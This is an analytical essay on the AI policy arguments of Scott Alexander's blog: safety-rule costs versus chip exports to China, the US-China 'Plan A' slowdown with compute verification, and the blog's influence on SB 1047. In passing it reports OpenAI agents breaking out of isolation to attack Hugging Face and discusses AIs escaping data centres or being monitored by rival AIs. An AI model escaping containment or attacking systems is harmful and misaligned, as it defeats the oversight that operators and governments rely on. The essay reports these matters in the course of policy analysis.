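By his rule of thumb, ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. If every further factor of ten adds the same amount, the lead in years is the base-10 logarithm of the compute ratio, multiplied by one or two. A 2% cost then sets America back by three to six days.

Alexander also raised the possibility that he was wrong by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such rules, but he didn't work out the result. Ten rules that each add 10% would multiply the cost of training by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and cut the lead from tenfold to about 3.9-fold. The table compares this with some of the figures he used for chip exports, which refer to the compute each country adds in 2026.

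| What changes | Lead before | Lead after | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% | 10 | 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Ten rules add 1% each | 10 | 9.1 | 2–5 weeks |
| Ten rules add 10% each | 10 | 3.9 | 5–10 months |
| China smuggles chips at its usual rate | 31 | 11.7 | 5–10 months |
| Nvidia sells China large numbers of a modern chip | 31 | 1.7 | 15–30 months |

So the pessimistic case is about as bad for America as the smuggling that Alexander wanted the government to stop. He was right that the current rules are trivial on his numbers, but a long series of more expensive ones wouldn't be. (The last two rows probably exaggerate the time lost, because one year's chips are only part of each country's total.)

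The time lost to safety rules depends little on the size of the original lead. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), put America's existing lead in AI supercomputers at fivefold. That lead is worth only eight to seventeen months by the same rule of thumb, but a 2% cost still takes away three to six days.

The cost of training matters much more. Testing that costs $25 million is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run but 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion one. GPT-4's training run cost about $41 million, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also cites a prediction that runs would reach about $1 billion in 2024 and about $10 billion in the next generation. Alexander's figure for GPT-6 is well above this trend. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of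 the bill, reports an expert estimate that the smallest run covered would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. For a company that trained one such model a year, $25 million of testing might add a third to the cost of training.

Two facts make this less important. SB 53's threshold for large developers is $500 million in annual revenue, so $25 million would be at most 5% of a large developer's revenue for the year. The biggest labs also spend far more on compute than their final training runs cost. IFP thought that most of the compute they use to develop models now goes to internal research, and testing would be a very small expense for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on chips, whatever a single run costs. Alexander's 0.1% is therefore about right for the leading companies, which are the ones that matter for his argument.

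### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but didn't think anyone could separate the cost of compliance from the rest of a company's work. When a company hires evaluators and lawyers, engineers have to meet them, wait for them and change their plans. His example was Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, he thought, slowed the business by far more than 2.5%. He also worried that more compliance work would put off the talented 22-year-olds whom labs want to hire.

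Alexander answered in the comments that his estimate already included this friction, which he had called complexity, staff and delay. The money alone came to 0.1–0.2%, and he had multiplied that by ten because people at the labs told him to. Raising the estimate again for friction would count it twice.

Krishnan accepted 1–2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but he thought Alexander was wrong to treat friction as a tax, because it limits how fast a company can move. A company can cover a tax by buying slightly fewer chips, but it can't make up for lost time that way. A rule that delayed every American model by a month would shrink the lead by a month, which by Alexander's rule of thumb is as bad as a 10–21% increase in the cost of training. A permanent slowdown would be worse, because the delay accumulates. Over five years, American labs would lose about five weeks if they worked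 2% more slowly, and six months if they worked 10% more slowly.

Krishnan was right that a percentage of training costs is a poor way to measure delay, but he didn't show that the delay would be large. Facebook's lawyers deal with contracts, patents, privacy and lawsuits worldwide, and he had no measure of how much they slow the company down. He later said he had pieced together the figure of 2,000, which includes some people who aren't lawyers. He also conceded that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. The people Alexander asked could at least see how their own labs worked, but Alexander didn't report how many there were or how they reached 1%.

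Krishnan also tried to show how much depended on other assumptions. He chose five uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and how soon China catches up, and gave each four levels. This produced 1,024 possible futures, and he asked the AI model Claude to choose the probabilities and simulate them. He didn't claim that the result was accurate. Alexander noted that it came out at about −1.5% for regulation, and asked whether a future in which rules slow America by 1–2% counted as a loss of the same size as one in which a lack of rules lets AI kill everyone. If so, the simulation left out the reason for having the rules. Krishnan replied that this helps the case for regulation only if the particular rules being proposed would prevent such a disaster, and he doubted that they would.

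### What has SB 53 actually cost?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no large developer seems to have published what it spends on complying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the law, treats basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be, as ones the state still has to settle. So even the companies may not know yet what full compliance will cost.

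The best indirect evidence suggests that the extra cost is low. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a developer meets the law's transparency report requirement if it already publishes the same information in the "system cards" or "model cards" that come with new models. Most of the leading labs were publishing these before the law existed, so the law mostly requires them to keep doing what they already did. Alexander's 1% includes testing that labs would do anyway, so the law may add less than that.

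Krishnan's worry about lawyers has some basis in the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company can be fined for violating its own safety framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A cautious company might respond by promising less. But the fines are too small to give it much reason to hold back a model worth billions.

People who expect much higher costs sometimes point to Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the European Union's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. If that applied to American training runs, a tenfold lead would fall to about 8.3-fold. But the estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law. The paper also cites a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of systems, which could be a large part of the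 budget for a small company's hiring software but would be a negligible part of the cost of a frontier model.

California's cost estimates for another set of rules support Alexander's distinction between models and applications. The state expected risk assessments by businesses that process personal information to cost $89–354 million in total in the first year, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. That is far more than a developer's $25 million of testing.

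Later rules may well cost more. Alexander expected audits next, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Alexander's other example, verifying the location of chips, drew more criticism. One of his readers thought that it would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres, and that the estimate of "maybe another 1%" was far too low. Alexander had admitted he didn't know the details.

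### The chips America offered to sell

Alexander's main answer to people who worried about even a 1% cost was that they should worry about chips instead. His figures came from IFP, which estimated how much AI computing power each country would gain in 2026. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's best chips, the B300, and three-quarters of these to stay in America. China would make the equivalent of only 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, America would therefore gain

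(0.75 × 6.89 million) / 167,000 ≈ 31

times as much as China. If China smuggled 4% of American production, as it apparently did in 2024, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12, which Alexander rounded to ten.

Nvidia was then lobbying to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. AI companies link thousands of chips together, so a Chinese lab could make up the difference by buying twice as many. IFP thought the lab would pay only about 20% more for the same computing power. If Chinese companies bought 45% of Nvidia's chips, and factories couldn't make more to replace them, America's compute advantage would fall to 1.7-fold. In IFP's most extreme scenario, in which other American companies also sold to China, China would gain slightly more compute than America.

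Some people argued for selling chips to China because it would otherwise learn to make its own. Alexander thought this was naive, because China has always wanted to be self-sufficient and could buy American chips while it developed its own. Others thought a chip shortage forced Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Alexander asked whether they would also like America to pass safety rules a hundred times stricter, since this would leave American labs short of chips too. They then lost interest in the argument.

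This is a good reply to anyone who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it chips, and Krishnan agreed that such people contradict themselves. It doesn't work against someone who opposes both, as one of Alexander's commenters did, because safety rules would still do a little harm to America's lead even if chip exports would do much more.

As of November 2026, the Trump administration had still not approved the sale he feared most, that of chips from the B300's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But in December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older chip that is still good enough to train advanced models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including that China and Macau could get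 at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers, and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Kozlowskyj's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (2026) reported that Chinese companies had ordered over two million H200s by February. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

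Then the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of this generation of chips in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, it announced that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why.

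The stranded chips equal about 160,000 B300s, nearly as many as IFP expected China to make that year. Under IFP's other assumptions, if Beijing had let them in, America's advantage for 2026 would have fallen from 11.7-fold to about 8.6-fold. That would shorten America's lead by two or three months, far more than the few days it would lose from Alexander's 2%. If China had received all two million chips, the advantage would have been about 5.3-fold.

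Beijing's refusal supports Alexander's claim that China wouldn't give up on making its own chips just because it could buy better ones. It also means the worst scenarios exaggerated the danger, since they assumed Chinese companies would be free to buy them. IFP had expected any Chinese restrictions to be short-lived or limited, because domestic factories couldn't meet demand.

Chinese companies could also rent American computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. This appeared to be legal even when buying the chips was not, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026, BIS issued a rule against this. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the data centre provides a Chinese company with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS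 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Alexander had named two of these countries, Malaysia and Singapore, as smuggling routes.

Renting may have mattered more than the disputed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), while $2.4 billion a quarter is less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia expected to lose nothing overall, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Smuggling also continued. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China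 as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips. By late 2026, American policy had moved a long way towards what Alexander wanted, after mostly moving the other way for a year.

### Might safety rules help America?

Alexander ended with four reasons why the rules might improve America's position. Measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for Chinese spies to get in, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Krishnan answered that labs already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress didn't seem to depend on stealing them. But if a stolen model would wipe out America's whole lead, lowering the chance of theft by about one percentage point would justify a 2% cost.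 It is hard to know whether SB 53 does even that, because it makes companies describe their security without setting a standard for it.

Chip tracking would bring a bigger benefit, because the technology that would help governments enforce a pause would also expose smugglers. On IFP's figures, ending smuggling would raise America's advantage from about 11.7-fold to 31-fold, which is worth five to ten months. That is easily more time than America would lose to all the rules that Alexander considered likely. However, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires chip tracking, so this benefit isn't a reason to support those laws. Tracking also can't reveal who is renting a chip held legally in Malaysia, so the government has to rely on data centres to check their customers.

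Alexander's third reason was that American rules might strengthen the people in China who want their own government to take safety seriously. This is plausible, since he described officials there as having the same argument about falling behind. But he offered little evidence that a California law would persuade them, and *Trust but Verify* lists only New York and Illinois as having followed SB 53.

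Finally, he argued that small rules now could prevent much larger ones later. Governments overreact to disasters, and even a minor one, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a handful of people sick, might affect the industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. He thought a 1% cost would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. A 1% cost sets American labs back by two or three days. If the overreaction would stop them for six months, that cost would be worth paying even if it lowered the chance of the disaster by only two percentage points.

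Krishnan also used aviation after 2001 as an example, but he thought it showed that sensible safeguards create an apparatus that then keeps growing. California offers some evidence for his view. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, and nine days later he ordered officials to speed up their implementation, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

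These events don't settle which of them was right. The order came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it may have been a response to the sort of incident Alexander had warned about rather than a natural consequence of SB 53. But SB 53 had been in force for six months by then and hadn't prevented the attack. A law that mostly requires companies to publish plans and report accidents might help officials know what to do after a disaster, but Alexander had no evidence that it would halve the chance of one.

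## How could a pause be enforced across countries?

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter of a pause suggests that America should negotiate one with China. The opponent answers that America can't pause on its own, because China would win. The supporter explains that both countries would have to pause, but the opponent keeps rewording the same objection until somebody cuts off his microphone.

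In between, the supporter guesses at better objections and answers them himself. China might refuse to sign, but he argues that it has more reason than America to want a pause because it is losing the race. It might sign and then cheat, so each side would monitor the other's data centres. People might lose the benefits of AI, so the two governments could agree in advance on a danger sign that would start the pause and the safeguards that would end it. He says existing chatbots would keep running, because only the training of new models would slow down.

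Alexander backed up his account of the supporters' position by quoting Yudkowsky, the campaign group PauseAI and David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent round of protests, who had all asked for an international pause. He was less fair to the opponents. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, several readers called the post a straw man, though one replied that two of the best-known critics of a pause, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, did argue almost exactly like this.

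Another commenter asked what supporters would do if China refused. Someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, no matter who builds it, might want America to pause anyway, and the commenter suspected that many supporters privately did, though nobody Alexander quoted had said so. That possibility helps explain why the two sides talk past each other, because opponents are thinking about failed talks or a broken treaty while supporters are describing a treaty that works. A third reader pointed out that China could use a pause in training to catch up on chips, unless the pause also covered chip factories. Supporters needed a detailed agreement to answer these objections.

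### What is Plan A?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published one that July. The group was already well known for "AI 2027", a scenario that ends in either human extinction or a dictatorship. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

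In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explained his part in the plan. He had done a lot of the writing for "AI 2027", which listed him as a co-author. He contributed less writing to Plan A, and he and the team decided not to list him, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely. He had also recently recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology the plan needs. He wrote that his posts about the plan gave only his own opinion.

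The plan is a year-by-year story with over a dozen technical supplements. It assumes that America makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. In the late 2020s, the two governments take joint control of advanced chips. From the early 2030s, they allow more capable AIs, but under a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising the ceiling once AIs are about as clever as the top human geniuses, and use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

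In the terms of the 2023 debate, this is a regulatory pause that two rivals run jointly. The gradual ceiling addresses the compute overhang much as Elmore had suggested.

Plan A doesn't require these genius-level AIs to be fully aligned. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Within days of Alexander's post, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents joined together to attack Hugging Face. The attack shows how much can go wrong when isolation fails, and Plan A would need isolation to hold for years. It doesn't show that AIs from rival companies would cooperate, because these agents all came from one company.

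In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that there would still be a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments adopted the plan. He defended it mainly by saying that every alternative was worse.

### From the chip factory to the training run

Suppose that Larkspur, the hypothetical company from the discussion of SB 1047, wants to buy ten thousand advanced chips and train a model. In the chips post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed the rules it would have to follow:

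1. The factory that makes the chips registers with its government and accepts inspections.
2. Larkspur registers as a buyer and also accepts inspections. It needs permission to resell the chips.
3. The chips go to a registered data centre, which has to be very secure against hackers.
4. Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips allows either the American or the Chinese government to halt them at any time. Until this is ready, the data centre has a cruder off switch.
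5. Larkspur enters basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database.
6. Someone has to be able to prove that the data centre is running the code Larkspur claims to be running.

The factory rule is the easiest to enforce because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design these chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the others. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

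The last rule is the hardest to check, because an inspector can't see what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to check. Devices on the network cables record the data that the chips exchange. The data centre then commits to these records, for example by handing over a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors pick some of the records at random and rerun the same computations on separate machines with no outside connection, so they don't take any of Larkspur's secrets with them. If the results differ, the data centre was doing something it hadn't declared.

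Random checks can work well even if inspectors look at very little. Suppose 1% of the work in a data centre belongs to a secret training run. The chance that 300 random samples include at least some of it is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the secret run makes up only 0.1% of the work, inspectors need about 3,000 samples. But this assumes the devices miss nothing, and a government that wanted to cheat would try to route its data around them. Alexander wrote that the technology was one to two years away. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, includes ways of refitting data centres so they can run models but not train them, which it says need more work.

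*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter rules than Plan A. Both would have America and China track chips and verify how people use them. But the agreement would cap the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence, while Plan A would let the ceiling rise and require companies to publish their research.

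### Is this like regulating Xanax?

Alexander wrote the chips post because critics had called these rules Orwellian. As a psychiatrist, he compared them to the American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections. Pharmacies also have to protect their stock and record each sale in a database that doctors can read. The rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and people who don't make, sell or take these drugs hardly notice the rules.

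He guessed that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, and wrote that the price of computing power falls by 30% a year. If both figures are right, about seven weeks of falling prices would cancel out a 5% increase. He expected the chip business to go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation to about the 95th. This estimate comes from three guesses, by himself, a chip expert and the AI model Claude Fable. His own guess for the later figure was the 75th percentile, the lowest of the three.

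The comparison with drug rules is a good answer to the worry that registering factories leads to tyranny. It works less well for the off switch, since no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Drug rules also still work even though many students take Adderall without a prescription, but an agreement between rivals might collapse if 10% of the chips went missing.

Alexander also listed five rules on chip sales that he said the Trump administration had enacted in January 2026, including checks on customers' identities and testing by independent laboratories. The rules were part of the decision to sell certain chips to China, as he mentioned near the end of the post, and hardly anyone had called them dystopian. They show chipmakers can handle the paperwork, but most people accept stricter rules on exports to a rival than on sales at home.

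### Phones and laptops

In 2023, Alexander expected a long pause to fail once people could train dangerous models on laptops. Critics of Plan A similarly worried that, because chips are general-purpose, governments would end up licensing every computer. He answered that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs $40,000, so a laptop that costs less doesn't contain one. Linking ordinary devices is very inefficient. The largest training run across many locations had reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used AI chips.

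The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. One reader of the March dialogue had suggested that China could do this secretly by having WeChat borrow 2% of the battery of 1.5 billion phones. If that also meant 2% of their computing power, it would equal 30 million phones. If the world has five billion phones and computers, 5% of them is 250 million, so the scheme would fall far short.

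The estimate will change as training methods improve. If they keep improving roughly threefold a year, then in two years a model as good as today's best would take only about 0.6–1.1% of today's devices, and the WeChat scheme would be close to enough. That model might not be dangerous, and linking the phones would still be difficult. But the safety margin depends on how quickly researchers improve their methods, which is why Plan A proposes slowing that progress.

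The plan would add another rule if production of consumer devices looked likely to double from its current level. Governments would limit or tax devices that could train AI, or companies would redesign their chips so they couldn't. Alexander promised that nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence. He also suggested that governments might skip this rule if AI didn't cause explosive economic growth, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten likewise thought it would apply only if demand grew rapidly. But Alexander wrote earlier in the post that production would double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The plan runs until 2040, so it would probably include some limit on consumer hardware even if the economy grew normally.

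### The end of new open-weight models

The drawback Alexander took most seriously was the loss of new open-weight models. After 2030, America and China would stop allowing big companies to train them, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

He gave two reasons why this might matter less than it seems. Training a leading model might cost $10 billion by 2030, and few companies would spend that much on something they give away. Governments might also ban open-weight models even without Plan A. He wrote that the American government had temporarily banned Claude Fable because people might use it for hacking or terrorism, and let it return after its maker, Anthropic, promised extra safeguards. Open-weight models can't have such safeguards, and he expected them to become as capable as Claude Fable within 6 to 12 months.

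The plan proposes open algorithms instead of open weights. A company could keep its model private but would have to publish the research behind it, so that any other company with as much computing power could build something similar. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading lab's compute.

Alexander was less hopeful. A government could adopt the ban and leave out the duty to publish, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it. Or America could threaten foreign companies until they blocked American users, and he thought the companies would always obey. Some people could get around this with a VPN, which hides a user's location, but most wouldn't.

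Another problem with the exchange is that open algorithms preserve competition but not the independence that people get from downloading a model. A published recipe helps a rival company that has $10 billion, but someone who downloads a model can run it privately, change it and keep it if its developer goes bankrupt. Alexander was also defending a broader ban than he had in 2024. SB 1047 would have let a company publish a model if tests showed it was safe, but Plan A, as he described it, makes no exception for harmless models.

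The ban may not be necessary. Replying to a critic, one of the plan's authors wrote that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". Dropping the ban would avoid the plan's clearest loss of freedom, and perhaps a fight with much of the industry. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter, whose signatories included Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that America should lead the world in open-weight AI.

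### Would China sign, and could it cheat?

Alexander thought China would have good reasons to sign. It shares many of America's worries about AI, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. This is harder to believe given the "fast follow" plan he described in November 2025, because a government that thinks it is winning the part of the race it cares about has less reason to accept American inspectors.

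*AI 2040*, a critical essay with the same title as the scenario, questions whether Plan A is actually a deal and makes a similar argument. It estimates that America leads in models by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. The plan's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't realise that a few months could be decisive, but America might then want the deal more.

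The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued that China accepts the benefits of international agreements and uses its power to avoid the burdens. This is a serious objection to a treaty based on promises. Plan A is meant to work even if both sides want to cheat, so critics need to explain how China would get around the inspections.

A secret project could start with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors don't find. According to Alexander, the authors calculate that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. That estimate depends heavily on slowing research. By a rough calculation, if training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after a little under four years China could do with the hidden 1.5% what it could once have done with all its chips. The authors hope to slow this progress, but they also want companies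 to publish their research, which would let the secret project use everyone else's discoveries.

This is one reason Alexander didn't want the agreement to move too slowly. Another is that agreements fall apart. The nuclear treaty New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He thought the two countries should get what they wanted from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

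Some of his readers worried more about their own government. One doubted that the American military would ever let Chinese agents inspect it, and imagined both sides negotiating a weak system so that each could cheat. Plan A can't prevent secret projects if both governments want them. Such projects would be slower without public testing and commercial money, but nobody outside could check whether they were safe.

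### Who decides, and who can read the conversations?

The critic of *AI 2040* was more worried about what happens when nobody cheats. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critic objected that international agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes, but in this scenario the two countries can only argue or switch off each other's computers.

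The threat of a shutdown is supposed to deter both sides from cheating, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a training run is dangerous. A country might also use the switch during a crisis over something else. If AI produced a fifth of America's income and a tenth of China's, a full shutdown would hurt America about twice as much, which might tempt China to use it. The plan's author replied that even this loose arrangement was much better than none, and invited the critic to suggest a better one. That may be true, but governments would probably want to know the procedure before they signed. A fixed cap on training would cause fewer of these disputes than Plan A, which requires the two governments to agree every time the cap rises.

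The critic also raised a privacy problem that Alexander's comparison to Xanax doesn't address. Inspectors who can read the data going in and out of AI chips can also read what people type. If most of the economy runs on AI by then, this would include business plans, political strategy and private conversations. Alexander had argued that companies already monitor their users, and that only Plan A would end this, because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AIs, so companies wouldn't store what people wrote.

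By the critic's account, this protection is very limited. The plan would reserve at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide for fully private consumer use, and allow up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without such privacy. A middle category with partial protection would get 100 million. The plan's author replied that a much larger share could be private, and that surveillance might be worse without a deal. So this part could be improved, but as written, it gives the critics a better case than Alexander admitted when he called claims of a surveillance state false.

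Alexander's main answer to the worry about concentrated power was that the current race already concentrates it. If one company builds superintelligence first, its owners or its government could end up controlling nearly everything. He expected Plan A to produce 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries with about equally good AIs. A commenter under the critical essay replied that any government able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version that gave itself more power, for example by dropping the privacy rules. The commenter added that governments would always have a reason to do this.

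Another reader, on Astral Codex Ten, thought the assumption that America makes only good decisions was so far-fetched that the plan's smaller problems hardly mattered. This is too dismissive, because describing what good decisions would look like can be useful. But the assumption matters more for the plan's protections for citizens than for its dealings with China. The chip rules are supposed to work even if each government distrusts the other, while the privacy and open-algorithm rules depend on governments choosing to limit themselves.

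Some of these objections apply more strongly to the stricter agreement:

| Objection | Plan A | Ban on large training runs and dangerous research |
|---|---|---|
| Limits could spread to phones and laptops | Probably from the mid-2030s | More likely the longer the ban lasts |
| Governments could read conversations with AIs | Yes, as written | Depends on how inspectors check the chips |
| Researchers would lose freedom | Partly, since they would have to publish | Yes, since some research would be illegal |
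| A country could cheat with hidden chips | Yes, and the danger grows over time | Yes, and a longer ban gives it more time |
| Governments would argue about what to allow | At every rise in the ceiling | Mainly about when to end the ban |

### What did Alexander think about pausing by 2026?

His fullest statement is *My AI Opinions*, a list of beliefs he published on Astral Codex Ten that June. He thought that if America approached China immediately, there was a 15% chance the two would agree on a well-designed pause that also satisfied most of the AI safety community. He put the chance of such an agreement before AI became too powerful for people to stop at about 40%.

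The second figure is higher mostly because he expected governments to change their minds. He gave a 50% chance to a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the September 11 attacks. If the chance of an agreement stayed at 15% without one, it would have to be about 65% with one to give 40% overall. That seems optimistic, since he also believed China was a notoriously difficult negotiating partner and American tech companies would lobby against a deal. He may also have been counting on a new president. For comparison, Plan A puts the chance of its own plan, or something like it, at 5–20%.

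He still put the risk that AI would kill everyone at about 20%, but he was less worried about a world without AI. In 2023, he had put the chance of ruin or serious decline within a century at 50% or more. He now put the chance of destruction during a thirty-year pause at 15%, split equally among engineered diseases, nuclear war and social decline.

In the same calculation as before, a thirty-year pause would have to cut the AI risk from 20% to about 6% to be worthwhile. If the 15% is spread evenly over the thirty years, a five-year pause would only have to cut it to about 18%. This fits his view that five-year pauses were "no-brainers" and that a thirty-year one was probably still good on balance. He also thought that if humanity survived AI, there was a 30% chance that AI would permanently ruin people's prospects in some other way, such as by helping someone become a dictator. The combined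 risk is 44%, and a thirty-year pause that could reduce both parts would only have to cut it to about 34%.

He had also become a little clearer about how much safer a pause could make AI. He estimated that the risk would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry. A five-year pause would be worthwhile if it achieved even an eighth of that reduction. But he also wrote that a pause would probably help alignment only "a little" and would mostly delay the danger. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate, because a pause would give alignment teams those extra years. A five-year pause would be worthwhile either way, but the case for a thirty-year pause depends on which he meant.

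| | October 2023 | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What he favoured | Willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause | A slowdown that America and China agree on and monitor together |
| How they would enforce it | Wanted to see the government's plan | Defended a detailed plan he had helped to write |
| Chance of a good agreement | No figure | 15% if America tried now, 40% eventually |
| Risk that AI kills everyone | About 20% | About 20% |
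| Danger without advanced AI | At least 50% over a century | 15% over thirty years |

In both years, he opposed one country pausing alone if that would let a hostile country get ahead. He still doubted that a total stop could last. He thought a good slowdown could gain 20 to 50 years, though people might not need all of them.

His attitude to activists changed the most. In 2023 he had mostly reported what they wanted, but by 2026 he was "nervously but committedly" supporting more activism for a pause, except by a few existing groups or people he thought might do harm. He worried that activists would spend their energy attacking alignment researchers and the most careful labs, or that they might win a badly designed pause that would calm the public without slowing AI much.

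## How much influence did the blog have on these fights?

Astral Codex Ten's arguments and terms certainly spread, at least among other writers. The blog plausibly also led some readers to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't have, especially those who gave money to candidates. There is no good evidence that it persuaded anyone with power over the outcome of these fights to change course.

### Who persuaded Scott Wiener?

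After Newsom's veto, Alexander wrote that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, but she later heard that he had taken her words to heart. Alexander called this part of the story behind SB 1047, so the senator was presumably Scott Wiener. Alexander didn't say when the meeting took place, who had asked her to go or who told her that it had worked.

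Wiener's account doesn't rule out that she played a part, but he credited other people. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, he said that people he trusted, who worked at AI labs or had founded start-ups, asked him to discuss AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, and the first version of SB 1047 came out of those conversations, which he has dated to early 2023. The maker of a documentary about the bill likewise found that Wiener was talking about AI safety by March 2023, the month of the open letter. The New York Times also traced the bill to these salons.

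The woman may have been one of dozens of people who talked to Wiener and still have been the first or the most persuasive. Alexander himself quoted the Times report and joked that the bill wasn't entirely due to his ex. Establishing more about her influence would require a date for the meeting and Wiener's word that it mattered.

Even then, the influence would be hers, not the blog's. Alexander doesn't claim that she used his essays or that anyone invited her because of them. She could have given the same briefing if he had never written about AI. The story is better evidence that Alexander's friends and the people advising Wiener belonged to the same small social circle.

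### Were the posts well timed?

Alexander wrote little about SB 1047 while legislators could still change it. Scene Wiki's page *SB 1047*, part of the machine-made archive of the blog, lists four posts that mention the bill, all from September and October 2024. The page omits his explainer from the spring, so at least five posts mention the bill.

| Post | Date in 2024 | Where the bill stood |
|---|---|---|
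| Explainer | Around the start of May | About three weeks before the state senate first voted |
| Monthly links | 12 September | Waiting for Newsom's decision |
| Open Thread 347 | Later in September | Waiting for Newsom's decision |
| Supporters' account of the fight | 10 October | Vetoed |
| Notes from a conference on progress | 24 October | Vetoed |

Only one senator voted against the bill in May, so there was almost nobody left to persuade in the senate. By August the opponents were gaining votes, and a widely read defence of the bill might have helped. The archive has no post from that summer, though it may be missing one.

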